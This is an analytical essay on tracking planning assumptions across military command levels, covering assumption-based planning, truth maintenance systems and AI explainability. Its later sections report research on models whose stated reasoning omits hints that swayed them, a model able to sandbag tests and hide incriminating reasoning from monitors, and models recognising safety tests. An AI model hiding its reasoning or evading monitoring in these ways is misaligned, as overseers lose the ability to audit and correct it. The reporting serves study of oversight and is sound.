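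A good signpost is unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake. In the bridge example, a signpost for A2 might be an hour without any vehicle arriving from the far side. A shaping action would be to send engineers to keep the road clear, and a hedging action would be to prepare a second route upstream.

A staff can't take every such action at once, so it uses the method to decide which ones can wait. An action can wait if the staff would have enough time to take it after a warning that the assumption will fail or, if there will be no warning, after the assumption fails. For instance, if the other depot could run dry without notice (A3) and new water takes ten hours to arrive, the division has to order that water before the convoy leaves.

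Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They propose to judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, and they call it a success because the Army's doctrine and personnel staffs had used it. That is weak evidence, since planners may like a method that doesn't improve their plans. They designed it for plans that look decades ahead and expect it to help most near the top of an organisation. A battalion with a convoy leaving at dawn can't hold a three-day workshop, but it could probably write down three assumptions and a signpost for each.

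### How software finds what an assumption supports

When an assumption fails, the staff also has to know which conclusions fail with it. Software called a truth maintenance system can track this. The version described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) seems to suit a chain of command best.

De Kleer's design has two parts. A problem solver draws conclusions and reports each step as a justification, which states what follows from what. The truth maintenance system stores the justifications and works out which assumptions each conclusion ultimately depends on. It treats every statement as a sealed unit and never examines the content. In the bridge example, the justifications are:

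A1 → the bridge is sound

the bridge is sound, and A2 → the convoy arrives on time

the convoy arrives on time, and A3 → commit the water reserve

For each conclusion, the system keeps the assumption sets, the smallest groups of assumptions that together suffice for it. To find these sets for a new conclusion, it takes one set from each statement the conclusion depends on, merges them, and repeats this for every combination of sets. It then discards any merged set that contains a smaller sufficient one or whose members contradict each other. "The bridge is sound" has the set {A1}, the convoy's arrival has {A1, A2}, and the recommendation has {A1, A2, A3}.

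If the battalion finds the aircrew's logbook and withdraws A1, all three conclusions lose their support, because every set in the example contains A1. They may still be true, but the division no longer has a reason to believe them.

Suppose that, before anyone finds the logbook, a patrol reports that it walked across the bridge and found it sound. It was dark, and there is another bridge a kilometre away, so this report depends on the assumption that the patrol inspected the right one (A4). The system adds a second set of assumptions to each conclusion.

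| Conclusion | Images only | Images and patrol | After A1 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | {A1} | {A1} or {A4} | {A4} |
| The convoy arrives on time | {A1, A2} | {A1, A2} or {A2, A4} | {A2, A4} |
| Commit the water reserve | {A1, A2, A3} | {A1, A2, A3} or {A2, A3, A4} | {A2, A3, A4} |

With the patrol's report, the recommendation still holds without A1. The table also shows the staff what to check next. A2 and A3 belong to both of the recommendation's sets, so losing either would overturn it, but it needs only one of A1 and A4. An officer with time for only two calls should ask about the road and the depot.

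The partner unit's report does not change the table because it relies on the same images. Its set is also {A1}, which the system already has, so the second report does not look like confirmation. If the staff wants to credit the partner's analysts for examining the images separately, it can add an assumption about each unit's reading of them. The bridge then has the sets {A1, A5} and {A1, A6}, and losing A1 still removes both.

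The sets don't show how likely any of this is, though a staff could attach a probability to each assumption.

### Assumptions that cannot both be true

The system also stores combinations of assumptions that contradict each other, which de Kleer calls nogoods. Suppose the engineers have one bulldozer and can keep only one road clear of mud. A2 holds only if they use it on the convoy's road, and A3 holds only if they use it on the road from the other depot. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but they can't both be true, so someone enters {A2, A3} as a nogood. The recommendation then loses all its support because it depends on both assumptions, but the conclusion that the convoy will arrive is still supported because it doesn't depend on A3.

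This kind of conflict is hard to find without a shared list, because the brigade made one assumption and the division made the other. De Kleer's earlier work on faults in electronic circuits used contradictions in a similar way. A program predicted a circuit's behavior by assuming that every component worked. When measurements contradicted the predictions, it narrowed the fault down to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal the most about the untested assumptions. This is also a good way for a staff to choose what to check next.

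De Kleer recommends that users never delete a justification. Instead, they should give each doubtful one its own assumption and contradict that assumption if the reasoning turns out to be wrong. His reason is speed, because a deletion can force the program to recalculate a great deal. The practice also helps auditors because it keeps the old reasoning on file. If every change were dated, an investigator could reconstruct which sets of assumptions supported the recommendation when the commander approved it.

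### What each command level would receive

The division needs the recommendation, its two assumption sets and a short table like this one, but not the images, the patrol's notes or the brigade's timetable.

| Assumption | Owner | Last checked | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the aircraft flew after the last flood | Battalion intelligence officer | Never | The logbook shows an earlier flight |
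| A2: the road beyond the bridge is open | Brigade planner | Never | No traffic from the far side for an hour |
| A3: another depot can cover other needs for twelve hours | Division logistics officer | Monday, 18:00 | Its stock falls below half |
| A4: the patrol inspected the right bridge | Patrol leader | Tuesday, 21:30 | Its recorded position does not match |

The word "never" in two rows is probably the most useful information in the table. It would also be awkward to write, which is a good reason to include the column on the form. When the battalion changes the entry for A1, software at the brigade and the division can recalculate what still has support without anyone resending the plan. Auditors can start with the owners' names.

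This requires every headquarters to use the same label for the same assumption. De Kleer warns that many of the system's advantages disappear if two identical statements get separate entries. If the partner unit records "imagery is current" as a new assumption, P1, the software will find two independent sets of assumptions for the bridge, and the double counting will return. A common numbering scheme would prevent some of this, but someone will often still have to notice that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

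### Intent, rules and authority on the way down

Higher headquarters send assumptions too, in the form of orders and settings. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, propose a language for this called RECITAL. It combines rules of engagement, which limit what a unit may do, with the commander's intent and with transfers of authority, which settle who or what may decide. These three usually reach a unit separately, which McDermott and Folds regard as a common cause of failure. RECITAL is meant to let both people and machines read them together. For the commander's intent, McDermott and Folds adopt an earlier scheme that separates the order's purpose, the key actions, the desired end state and any further guidance.

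They also want the same information to exist at six levels of detail, so that readers can ask for more when they need it. The first level takes at most 10 seconds to present, the second at most 30 seconds, and the fourth up to half an hour. The sixth contains the full logs.

Their example, an invented mission to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, shows the risk of reading only the first levels. At the first level, a commander learns that a drone will destroy shallow mines and stay out of an Iranian no-fly zone. The fourth level adds a rule against drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. A reader doesn't learn until the fifth level that the ship's own drone has to fly at 2,000 feet or lower to detect mines, and that one corner of the search area is about nine and a half miles from the Iranian island of Qeshm. If the island counts as coast,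 that drone can't search the corner without breaking the rule. In de Kleer's terms, the rule, the sensor and the search area form a nogood. Software could show the commander this conflict on the first screen, if someone had entered all three.

An army could treat settings the same way. When a division sends its brigades a route planner that gives speed a weight of 0.7, the division could label that weight with a purpose, an owner, an operation and an expiry date. The weight would then appear in the assumption set of every route the planner recommends. A brigade officer could see that the recommendation depends on the weight, and whether the brigade has the authority to change that weight.

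McDermott and Folds call their work "highly conceptual". They built a simple demonstration of the display but report no user tests, so their work does not yet show whether officers would ask for the fifth level when they need it.

### Recording the objections as well

An assumption set lists what supports a conclusion, but the next command level may also want to know what objections officers raised. CISpaces, a research tool for intelligence analysts by Alice Toniolo and colleagues, lets analysts draw their claims as a diagram, with links showing which claims support or conflict with each other. The software recognises common patterns of argument and suggests critical questions for each. If a claim depends on a witness, for example, one question might be whether the witness was in a position to see what happened. If the analyst can only answer "we assume so", they have identified an assumption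 to add to the list.

The software then works out which groups of claims are defensible. Roughly, a group is defensible if its claims don't conflict and it includes an answer to every objection to any of them. Take the claim that the images show a sound bridge. Someone objects that the aircraft flew before the flood, and the battalion replies that the time stamp on the images is later. If nobody disputes the time stamp, the original claim stands. But if the aircrew insist that the camera's clock was wrong and the battalion insists it was right, there are two defensible positions. In one, the clock was right and the images are recent. In the other, the clock was wrong and the images may be useless. The division would see that the disagreement depends only on whether the clock was right.

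Drawing the diagram takes time, so this method may suit an intelligence assessment that takes a week better than a convoy plan that takes an hour.

### When there are too many sets

A set of n assumptions has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 20 assumptions give more than a million. De Kleer's system can still handle about a thousand assumptions in practice, because it stores only the smallest sets that support a conclusion and the smallest sets that lead to a contradiction. The number of stored sets can also grow quickly. If a plan uses ten crossings, and three independent reports support each one, the plan has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, supporting sets.

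DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, call this a label explosion and avoid it with a program that can treat an intermediate conclusion as an assumption and stop tracing there. If "the bridge is sound" becomes assumption B, the water recommendation has just one set, {B, A2, A3}, however many reports support B. The program works out the rest only when a user asks a question. If the division asks whether the recommendation still stands on A2, A3 and A4, the program first adds whatever these imply. A4 implies B, so the expanded group contains B, A2 and A3, and the recommendation stands. It would not stand on A2 and A3 alone.

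This closely resembles what a chain of command already does, since the battalion's conclusion becomes the brigade's starting point. Unlike a chain of command, the program keeps the information needed to trace a conclusion back to its assumptions. DeCoste and Collins report that their version took significantly less computing than de Kleer's when used with a program that reasons about physical systems. However, it answers some questions more slowly, and in an army, tracing a conclusion back may depend on a radio link to the battalion.

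People can examine far fewer combinations of failed assumptions than computers can. Dewar and colleagues note that M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, which is more than eight million for 23 assumptions. They advise planners to consider each failure separately and to examine a combination only when there is a clear reason. This suits a staff with a deadline, but it would miss the conflict over the bulldozer unless someone happened to notice it. A display could begin with the assumptions that appear in every set, which would take two lines in the bridge example.

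If a list is still too long, Dewar and colleagues want leaders to decide what to drop, or at least to authorise the cuts explicitly. Dropping an assumption removes a choice that the leaders might have wanted, so an auditor would want to know who dropped it.

### Assumptions that nobody has found

A list of assumptions contains only those that somebody recorded. De Kleer acknowledges that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult, and his system doesn't help with this. Machine learning makes it harder. The ICRC notes that as such systems become more complex, their assumptions become harder to show to users or to validate, whether during development, testing or use. For example, if the battalion's image model has learned to associate clean railings with a sound bridge, no officer will list that assumption.

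A staff can still list a broader assumption about the model as a whole, such as "this model works on old masonry bridges". This doesn't reveal what the model learned, but the assumption has an owner and a warning sign. When a masonry bridge fails unexpectedly, the software can find every plan that depended on the assumption.

An assurance case can supply the content of such an entry. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use and setting, and is common in aviation and other safety-critical industries. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results. Many assurance cases use a standard notation with a symbol for assumptions. If the case for the image model covers only concrete bridges, the battalion's software can add "the bridge is concrete" to the assumptions listed for every assessment, and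 an officer at the river could see at a glance if it was false.

Outsiders can find some of the remaining assumptions. Dewar and colleagues asked a group of Army officers and RAND experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. The group had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed, and the team compared them with its list. One assumption it found in the Army's plans was that the United States would still act as the world's policeman. A shorter version could work for a convoy. An officer from another unit who knows nothing about the plan could ask ten yes-or-no questions before approving it, probably including "Has anyone driven on the far road today?"

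Language models can also read a plan and suggest the assumptions behind it, and they are fast enough to do this for every plan. Whether this helps depends on how many important assumptions a model misses and how many pointless ones it adds. Suppose a plan has ten important assumptions, and a model suggests 40, including eight of the ten. It has missed a fifth of the important assumptions, and an officer has to read five suggestions for every useful one. That may be worthwhile before a deliberate attack but not before a routine supply run.

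An army could measure both rates on its own past plans, including some that failed for reasons it now understands. It should use plans that were never public, since a model may have read published plans and accounts of what went wrong with them in training. Earlier models had trouble with incomplete questions in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, which gives some reason to expect misses. If a model wrote the plan, its list of the plan's assumptions also does not establish what the model itself relied on.

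### When the list becomes a formality

If every plan needs a list of assumptions, a tired staff will copy yesterday's. Assurance cases have turned into paperwork exercises in a similar way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed them, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They saw no need to examine that assumption, and it undermined the safety case.

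According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a description of Dewar's book, unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. This can happen even when the assumption is written down, because familiar entries in any list are easy to forget, such as one that has appeared in every plan for a year.

Staff filling in the form could name the one assumption most likely to make the plan fail, which is harder to copy from the day before than a list of twelve. Software could mark an assumption as expired when its owner hasn't checked it within a set time, and show the conclusions that depend on it as unsupported until someone does. If the owner renews it without checking, the record will still show who renewed it and when. That may make people more careful, or they may just get used to renewing assumptions without checking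 them.

An inspector can also test whether staff keep the lists up to date by counting how often anyone withdraws an assumption. Roads close and depots run short in any real operation, so if a brigade has filed 200 plans in a flood without withdrawing any assumptions, its staff has probably stopped checking them.

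## The case for having the AI system explain itself

If the battalion's image model has learned to treat clean railings as a sign of a sound bridge, that rule exists only in the model's parameters, and neither a provenance record nor a list of assumptions will contain it. People who want AI systems to explain themselves argue from cases like this that only querying the model can reveal its learned assumptions.

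If the system could explain its recommendations on request, a division officer could ask at any hour why it recommends committing the water reserve, and then question any part of the answer that looked weak.

Engineers can get an explanation from almost any model by changing its inputs and watching how the output changes. A user can also ask a language model for its reasons, which is much easier but much less reliable.

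### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One common method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the battalion's model uses only two inputs, the condition of the bridge deck and the water level. Engineers run the model with every combination of these inputs.

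| Inputs the model has | Probability that the bridge holds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Deck condition only | 0.7 |
| Water level only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

They then add the inputs one at a time, in both possible orders. When deck condition comes first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.2. When it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. Its credit is the average of the two gains, and the water level's credit follows in the same way:

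deck condition = (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25

water level = (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15

The credits add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. On their own, the inputs would have added only 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears only when the model has both inputs, and the method splits it equally between them.

Neither figure reveals A1, the assumption that the aircraft took the images after the last flood. The image date was never an input, so the calculation cannot assign it any credit, and both figures would be the same whether the images were taken yesterday or last month. An officer who reads that the water level received a credit of 0.15 might think to ask when somebody last measured it, but that good question would come from the officer's own experience.

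Attribution works best with real images, where engineers divide the picture into patches and display each patch's credit as a heat map. If the map is bright over the railings and dark over the piers, an engineer can see that the model is relying on the wrong part of the bridge, which no log or list would have shown.

Twenty patches already have more than a million combinations, so the software estimates the credits from a sample of them. Most trained models also have no setting for a missing input, so for rows such as "neither", engineers fill in typical values and must decide what counts as typical. If the 0.5 came from all kinds of bridges and the engineers switched to bridges in flooded areas, the four probabilities might become 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The credit for deck condition would then be 0.35 and the credit for water level 0.25, although neither the model nor the bridge had changed.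 The choice of typical values is therefore an assumption in the explanation itself, and a division that receives the credits without it can misread them.

Attribution is also less useful further up the chain of command. The division's system takes the brigade's estimate for the convoy as a single input. Attribution might show that this estimate accounted for most of the recommendation on the water reserve, but it can't trace what the estimate was based on without the brigade's and the battalion's models.

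### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually a small one, that would have led to a different output. Suppose the division's system recommends committing the reserve whenever the convoy has at least a 0.65 chance of arriving on time. At present the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the 0.8 for the rest of the journey stays the same, the recommendation changes when the bridge's probability falls below

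0.65 / 0.8 ≈ 0.81

This explanation would show a commander that the recommendation about water depends on a bridge, and that the bridge's estimated probability, 0.9, is not far above the 0.81 at which the recommendation would change. The commander could then ask the battalion how sure it is about the bridge without knowing how the image model works. In the earlier calculation, an officer's doubt about the age of the images lowered the bridge's probability to 0.78, which would reverse the recommendation.

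One recommendation has many counterfactuals. This one would also change if the figure for the rest of the journey fell below about 0.72, or perhaps if the other depot lost half its stock. All of these can be true at once, and whoever designs the display decides which ones the commander sees. The designer can't simply pick the smallest change, because there is no natural way to compare a change of 0.09 in the figure for the bridge with a thousand litres of water.

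A counterfactual also shows how the system's output would change, not what would happen at the river. If the image model would still rate the bridge as sound with the water two metres higher, the bridge would not necessarily survive. The model may be giving too little weight to the water level, which an engineer would want to know before the convoy leaves.

Someone who asks "why?" often has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the fuller question, such as "Why the northern route and not the southern one?" For the route planner with a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, the answer is exact:

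speed: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +0.21

safety: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.12

The northern route scores 0.09 higher because, at these weights, its advantage in speed outweighs its disadvantage in safety. The brigade officer who knows that families are walking along the northern road can now see that safety counted against this route and that the division's setting overrode it. The explanation recovers the hidden assumption completely only because the planner is a written formula. For a learned model, engineers would usually have to approximate the advantage and disadvantage being compared.

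Contrastive questions can also expose options that nobody considered. If the division asks why the system chose trucks and not boats, and the software has no score for boats, the useful answer is that boats were not among the options the software compared. A language model could easily produce a fluent paragraph on the drawbacks of boats instead, even if boats played no part in its recommendation.

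### COA-GPT and reasons written to a template

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an experimental US Army assistant that drafts courses of action with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. A commander enters the mission, the terrain and the units on both sides, gets a draft within seconds and corrects it in ordinary language. The researchers tested it on an invented battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which a force has to cross a river and seize an objective on the far side.

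The system's instructions require every plan to include an overview that explains why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. Army staffs screen plans by these criteria and may reject a plan that fails one of them, but under the template the model only argues that its plan passes. The overview also comes first, so a model that follows the template argues for the plan before giving any unit an order. The prompt printed in the paper requests only one course of action, yet the model must still explain how it differs from the others. The reasons may well be right, but a reader learns little from their presence, because the model would probably have written similar ones for a bad plan.

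The prompt also presents assumptions as facts. It describes four bridges that "can be used to cross this river" and gives the exact position of every enemy unit. A plan that sends tanks across one of these bridges assumes that the bridge will carry them, but the model has no reason to mention this because the prompt already presents the bridge as usable. If a similar system took over the brigade's planning in the flood, the battalion's report on the bridge would probably appear in the prompt the same way, as a statement that trucks can use it.

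Goecks and Waytowich tested each version with five plans and ran each plan ten times. A plan earned ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for every retreat across a bridge and every friendly unit lost. The best version, which included human corrections, scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average. The plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, possibly because each unit had to follow its first order to the end. None of the measures covers the overviews, so the experiment provides no evidence about the reasons given for the plans.

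In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, objects that this scoring presumes "a perfectly observable and entirely deterministic world". He fears that the scoring could give commanders a false sense of objectivity. He is right about the test, though Goecks and Waytowich describe the game as mostly deterministic and plan to add less predictable opponents. The same worry applies to the written reasons, because if the model receives every position as certain, its explanation is likely to sound equally certain.

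COA-GPT's template is unusual, but language models may often leave their assumptions unstated. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) had people rate 240 language-model responses to prompts that included maritime cases, such as whether an approaching object is a ship and whether to engage or withdraw. On a five-point scale, the average ratings for plausibility and for how easily someone could act on the response were between 3.4 and 4.2. The average for making assumptions, sources or reasoning explicit was only 2.43. That is only a rough figure, because the raters agreed little about this quality. Their reliability score was 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If officers disagreed as much about whether a text discloses its assumptions, they would find it hard to enforce a rule requiring disclosure.

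### When the stated reason is not the real one

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. Suppose a division's language model recommends committing the reserve and explains that two units have reported that the bridge is sound. Its standing instructions, which the staff never see, include a line saying that the commander likes to act early. An engineer deletes that line and runs the model 20 more times, and it now mostly recommends waiting. The explanation was accurate about the two reports, but it omitted the line about the commander, which had shifted the recommendation toward committing the reserve.

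If the AI system's stated reasons are not what led to its recommendation, that may matter less than it seems for a commander who must decide tonight. The reasons can still be good, and the staff can check them, for example by finding out whether two units inspected the bridge separately. The mismatch matters far more to an auditor, or to anyone trying to prevent the same mistake in future, because they might spend months improving bridge reports that had little effect on the recommendation.

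Researchers test for faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts the main early experiments. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the cues. That year Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

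In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a staff officer shouldn't assume that a long, detailed explanation is complete.

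Young repeated this experiment with 12 open-weight models, which organisations can run on their own computers, including several released around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with hints such as a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer or leaked information. Across 41,832 runs, the rate at which a model acknowledged hints that had changed its answers ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. An army could therefore compare models on faithfulness before choosing one. The figures are less precise than they look, however, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

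These models write a long working text, often called thinking, before a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the answer matched a misleading hint and looked for signs of the hint in both texts.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and in the answer | 32.4% |
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
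| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate of acknowledgement in the first study, mentioned the hint only in its thinking in 92.5 per cent of these cases. A headquarters that forwarded the model's answers and discarded the thinking would lose almost every sign of what had influenced them. This is uncertainty absorption within a single output, and it is fairly easy to remedy by storing the thinking text with the answer, so that the next command level can open it when a decision is important enough. This works only if the provider supplies the full text rather than a summary.

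Young searched for mentions of the hints using keywords such as "professor", "source" and "pattern". He calls this method conservative because a model may refer to a hint in other words. It could also detect mentions that aren't there, since a long argument about physics may use "source" or "pattern" in an unrelated sense. The study also counts every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, which could include some mistakes the model would have made anyway.

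Exam questions with planted hints differ greatly from staff work, but a staff could run the same test on its own material. It could give the model 100 old planning problems, each with and without a note that the general prefers the northern route. If the recommendation changed in 30 cases and the model's stated reasons mentioned the note in 12 of those, the acknowledgement rate would be 40 per cent. The staff would have to run each case several times to separate the effect of the note from chance.

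When a problem comes down to a calculation, a system can be designed to give a faithful explanation. Young describes work by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a small program that computes the answer. The program is the real reason for the answer, and anyone can read it. In the bridge example, it would multiply 0.9 by 0.8 and compare the result with 0.65. But it would not show why the model used 0.9 without checking the image date, and Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning.

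### What developers say about their newer models

The strongest commercial models are newer than those in Young's studies, and most of what outsiders know about their reasoning comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, which is possible even if the reasoning is not entirely faithful. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

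Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which someone had told the model to hide, and that overall Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A logistics staff would not normally tell the model to hide. Still, OpenAI concludes, with little commercial interest in admitting it, that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

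Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model quite often reasons about being graded and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". It also describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The two companies measure different things, so their results don't show whose model is easier to audit, but both found their new model's reasoning harder to use than that of earlier models.

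Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes another problem, which a staff would meet more often. The company found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In interviews about its own circumstances, the model also often said that it cannot introspect reliably. If such a model writes that it is confident the bridge images are recent, the division should ask for the flight log.

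Written reasoning could become less informative still. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning steps at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Armed forces could support such a standard by writing it into their contracts, though they might then have to accept a slower or weaker model.

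### Looking inside the model

If a model's written reasons are incomplete, researchers can try to read its internal state directly. A language model processes text in many layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens that turns these numbers into a short list of words.

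They first measured how a small change in the numbers at a given layer affects the model's final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand different prompts, so that it would reflect what the numbers generally lead the model to say and not their use in one particular text. The lens then applies this average to a new case:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

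Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and J is that layer's averaged effect on the last layer. The model's own matrix W converts the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers, and softmax makes the scores add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are those the internal state disposes the model to output, even if it never outputs them.

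In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the representations behind those words, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This is better evidence than the words alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour.

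A staff might hope to use the lens on the division's language model. If the lens ranked "outdated" high as the model read an undated bridge report, but the model's written answer mentioned no doubt, an analyst would have found a warning that the answer left out. This use is speculative, and the method faces several obstacles before a command post could use it.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It could show "flood" or "old", but not an assumption that relates several things, such as "the aircraft flew after the last flood". Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, and they say the lens captures the model's internal structure only approximately and incompletely. The lists it produces for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

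The lens may also miss many assumptions. In its plain-language account of the research, Anthropic writes that the model could still converse normally when researchers blocked the representations the lens identifies, although it lost more complex abilities. These representations play no part in most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts. A language model's habit of treating any bridge in a military report as usable might work automatically in the same way and never appear in the list. An empty result would therefore not show that the model had made no such assumption.

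Somebody would also have to read the output, which for a 2,000-token report from a 60-layer model is 120,000 lists of words. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a unit using a commercial model over a network would not normally have. Outsiders can try the method on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example this way. For now, the method would suit a laboratory inspecting a model before the army adopts it, or an investigator with weeks to spare, better than an officer who must decide quickly about a waiting convoy.

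### When one model explains another's output

In the bridge example, the division's language model receives no aerial images, only a convoy plan that relies on the image model's 0.9. If the commander asks why the bridge is sound, the language model can refer to the report. It can also write that the piers show no visible damage, which is a plausible finding for an image model but one that nobody has reported. A reader at division cannot easily tell the two kinds of answer apart.

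A more faithful explanation would omit the invented piers but would still lack the reason the bridge was judged sound. Even a perfectly faithful explanation from the division's model would end with "the brigade's plan treats the bridge as sound", because the model had no other information about the bridge. The reasons are in the image model, two levels down. To reach them, the division's software would have to pass the question to the brigade and then to the battalion, where an engineer could produce a heat map and the provenance record could supply the time of the flight. Until such links exist, the software could at least label each sentence drawn from a report with its source and mark the rest as the model's inference.

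A headquarters might instead ask a second language model to read the first one's thinking and explain it to the commander. The second model may leave out conditions, as models often do when summarising, and it has no access to anything the first did not write down. If both come from the same developer, they may also miss the same things. The second model's agreement would then add about as little independent evidence as the partner unit's report on the same images.

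In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) would give up on explanation for an AI system's most creative recommendations. They argue that commanders will understand such a system less as it gets better at strategy, and that it may give them a plausible, comforting story that has little to do with its actual computation. They would have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems agreed, and a human would step in if they disagreed. This could expose the clean railings, unless the other systems had learned the same shortcut. It would not expose A1 if every system received the same week-old images.

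The argument is also more convincing for a brilliant plan that no officer would have thought of than for ordinary staff work. For example, a commander can understand why a convoy needs a bridge, and only needs to be told that the bridge may not be available.

How explanations hold up over several command levels is largely unstudied. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda written mostly at the US Army's research laboratory, found that work on AI systems arranged in a hierarchy typically covers only two levels, with people giving feedback at only one of them. It also lists how to give people information that suits their role as an open question. As a simple first experiment, an army could give a battalion's image model week-old pictures, let the brigade's and the division's systems build on the result,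 and ask the division's model why it recommends committing the water. The army could then measure how often the model gives the date of the pictures, after as many follow-up questions as an officer has time for.

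## The case for relying on testing and limits on use instead of explanation

Testers can find out whether an image model treats clean railings as a sign that a bridge is sound without needing an explanation of its output. They give the model pictures of sound bridges with dirty railings and weak bridges with clean ones, and count its mistakes. If it makes too many, the battalion doesn't get the model, so division staff don't have to check for this flaw themselves.

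People who favour this approach want to deal with a system's assumptions before anyone uses it. Testers find out where the system works, and commanders forbid its use everywhere else. Tests measure what the system does, so commanders don't have to rely on a written explanation that may omit what influenced the answer. Testing also takes place months before an operation, when people have time to think, and the result can be a short list of conditions that any headquarters can read.

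### Wood's argument against requiring explanations

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that armies should demand it in general. His argument, which is mostly about such weapons, amounts to five premises:

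1. To use a weapon responsibly, soldiers must be able to predict when it will work and when it won't. They don't need to know why.
2. Many military systems are predictable without any explanation. A missile that homes in on radar signals usually contains no AI, and simple AI is easy to understand anyway.
3. An opaque system can also be predictable, if its developers train and test it in enough situations.
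4. Explanations do little to help users predict a system during an operation, and they can mislead.
5. Someone who has trained with a particular system predicts it better than a stranger who reads its explanations.

Wood concludes that armies should put their effort into close teams of people and machines. He would reserve explanations for designers and for engineers who need to find out why a system misbehaved.

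Any opaque system can surprise its users, so Wood has to say in what sense it is predictable. He uses Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can say in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent to do the job. It is more useful to ask whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle. Wood assumes here that developers act in good faith and that the system doesn't keep learning once it is in use.

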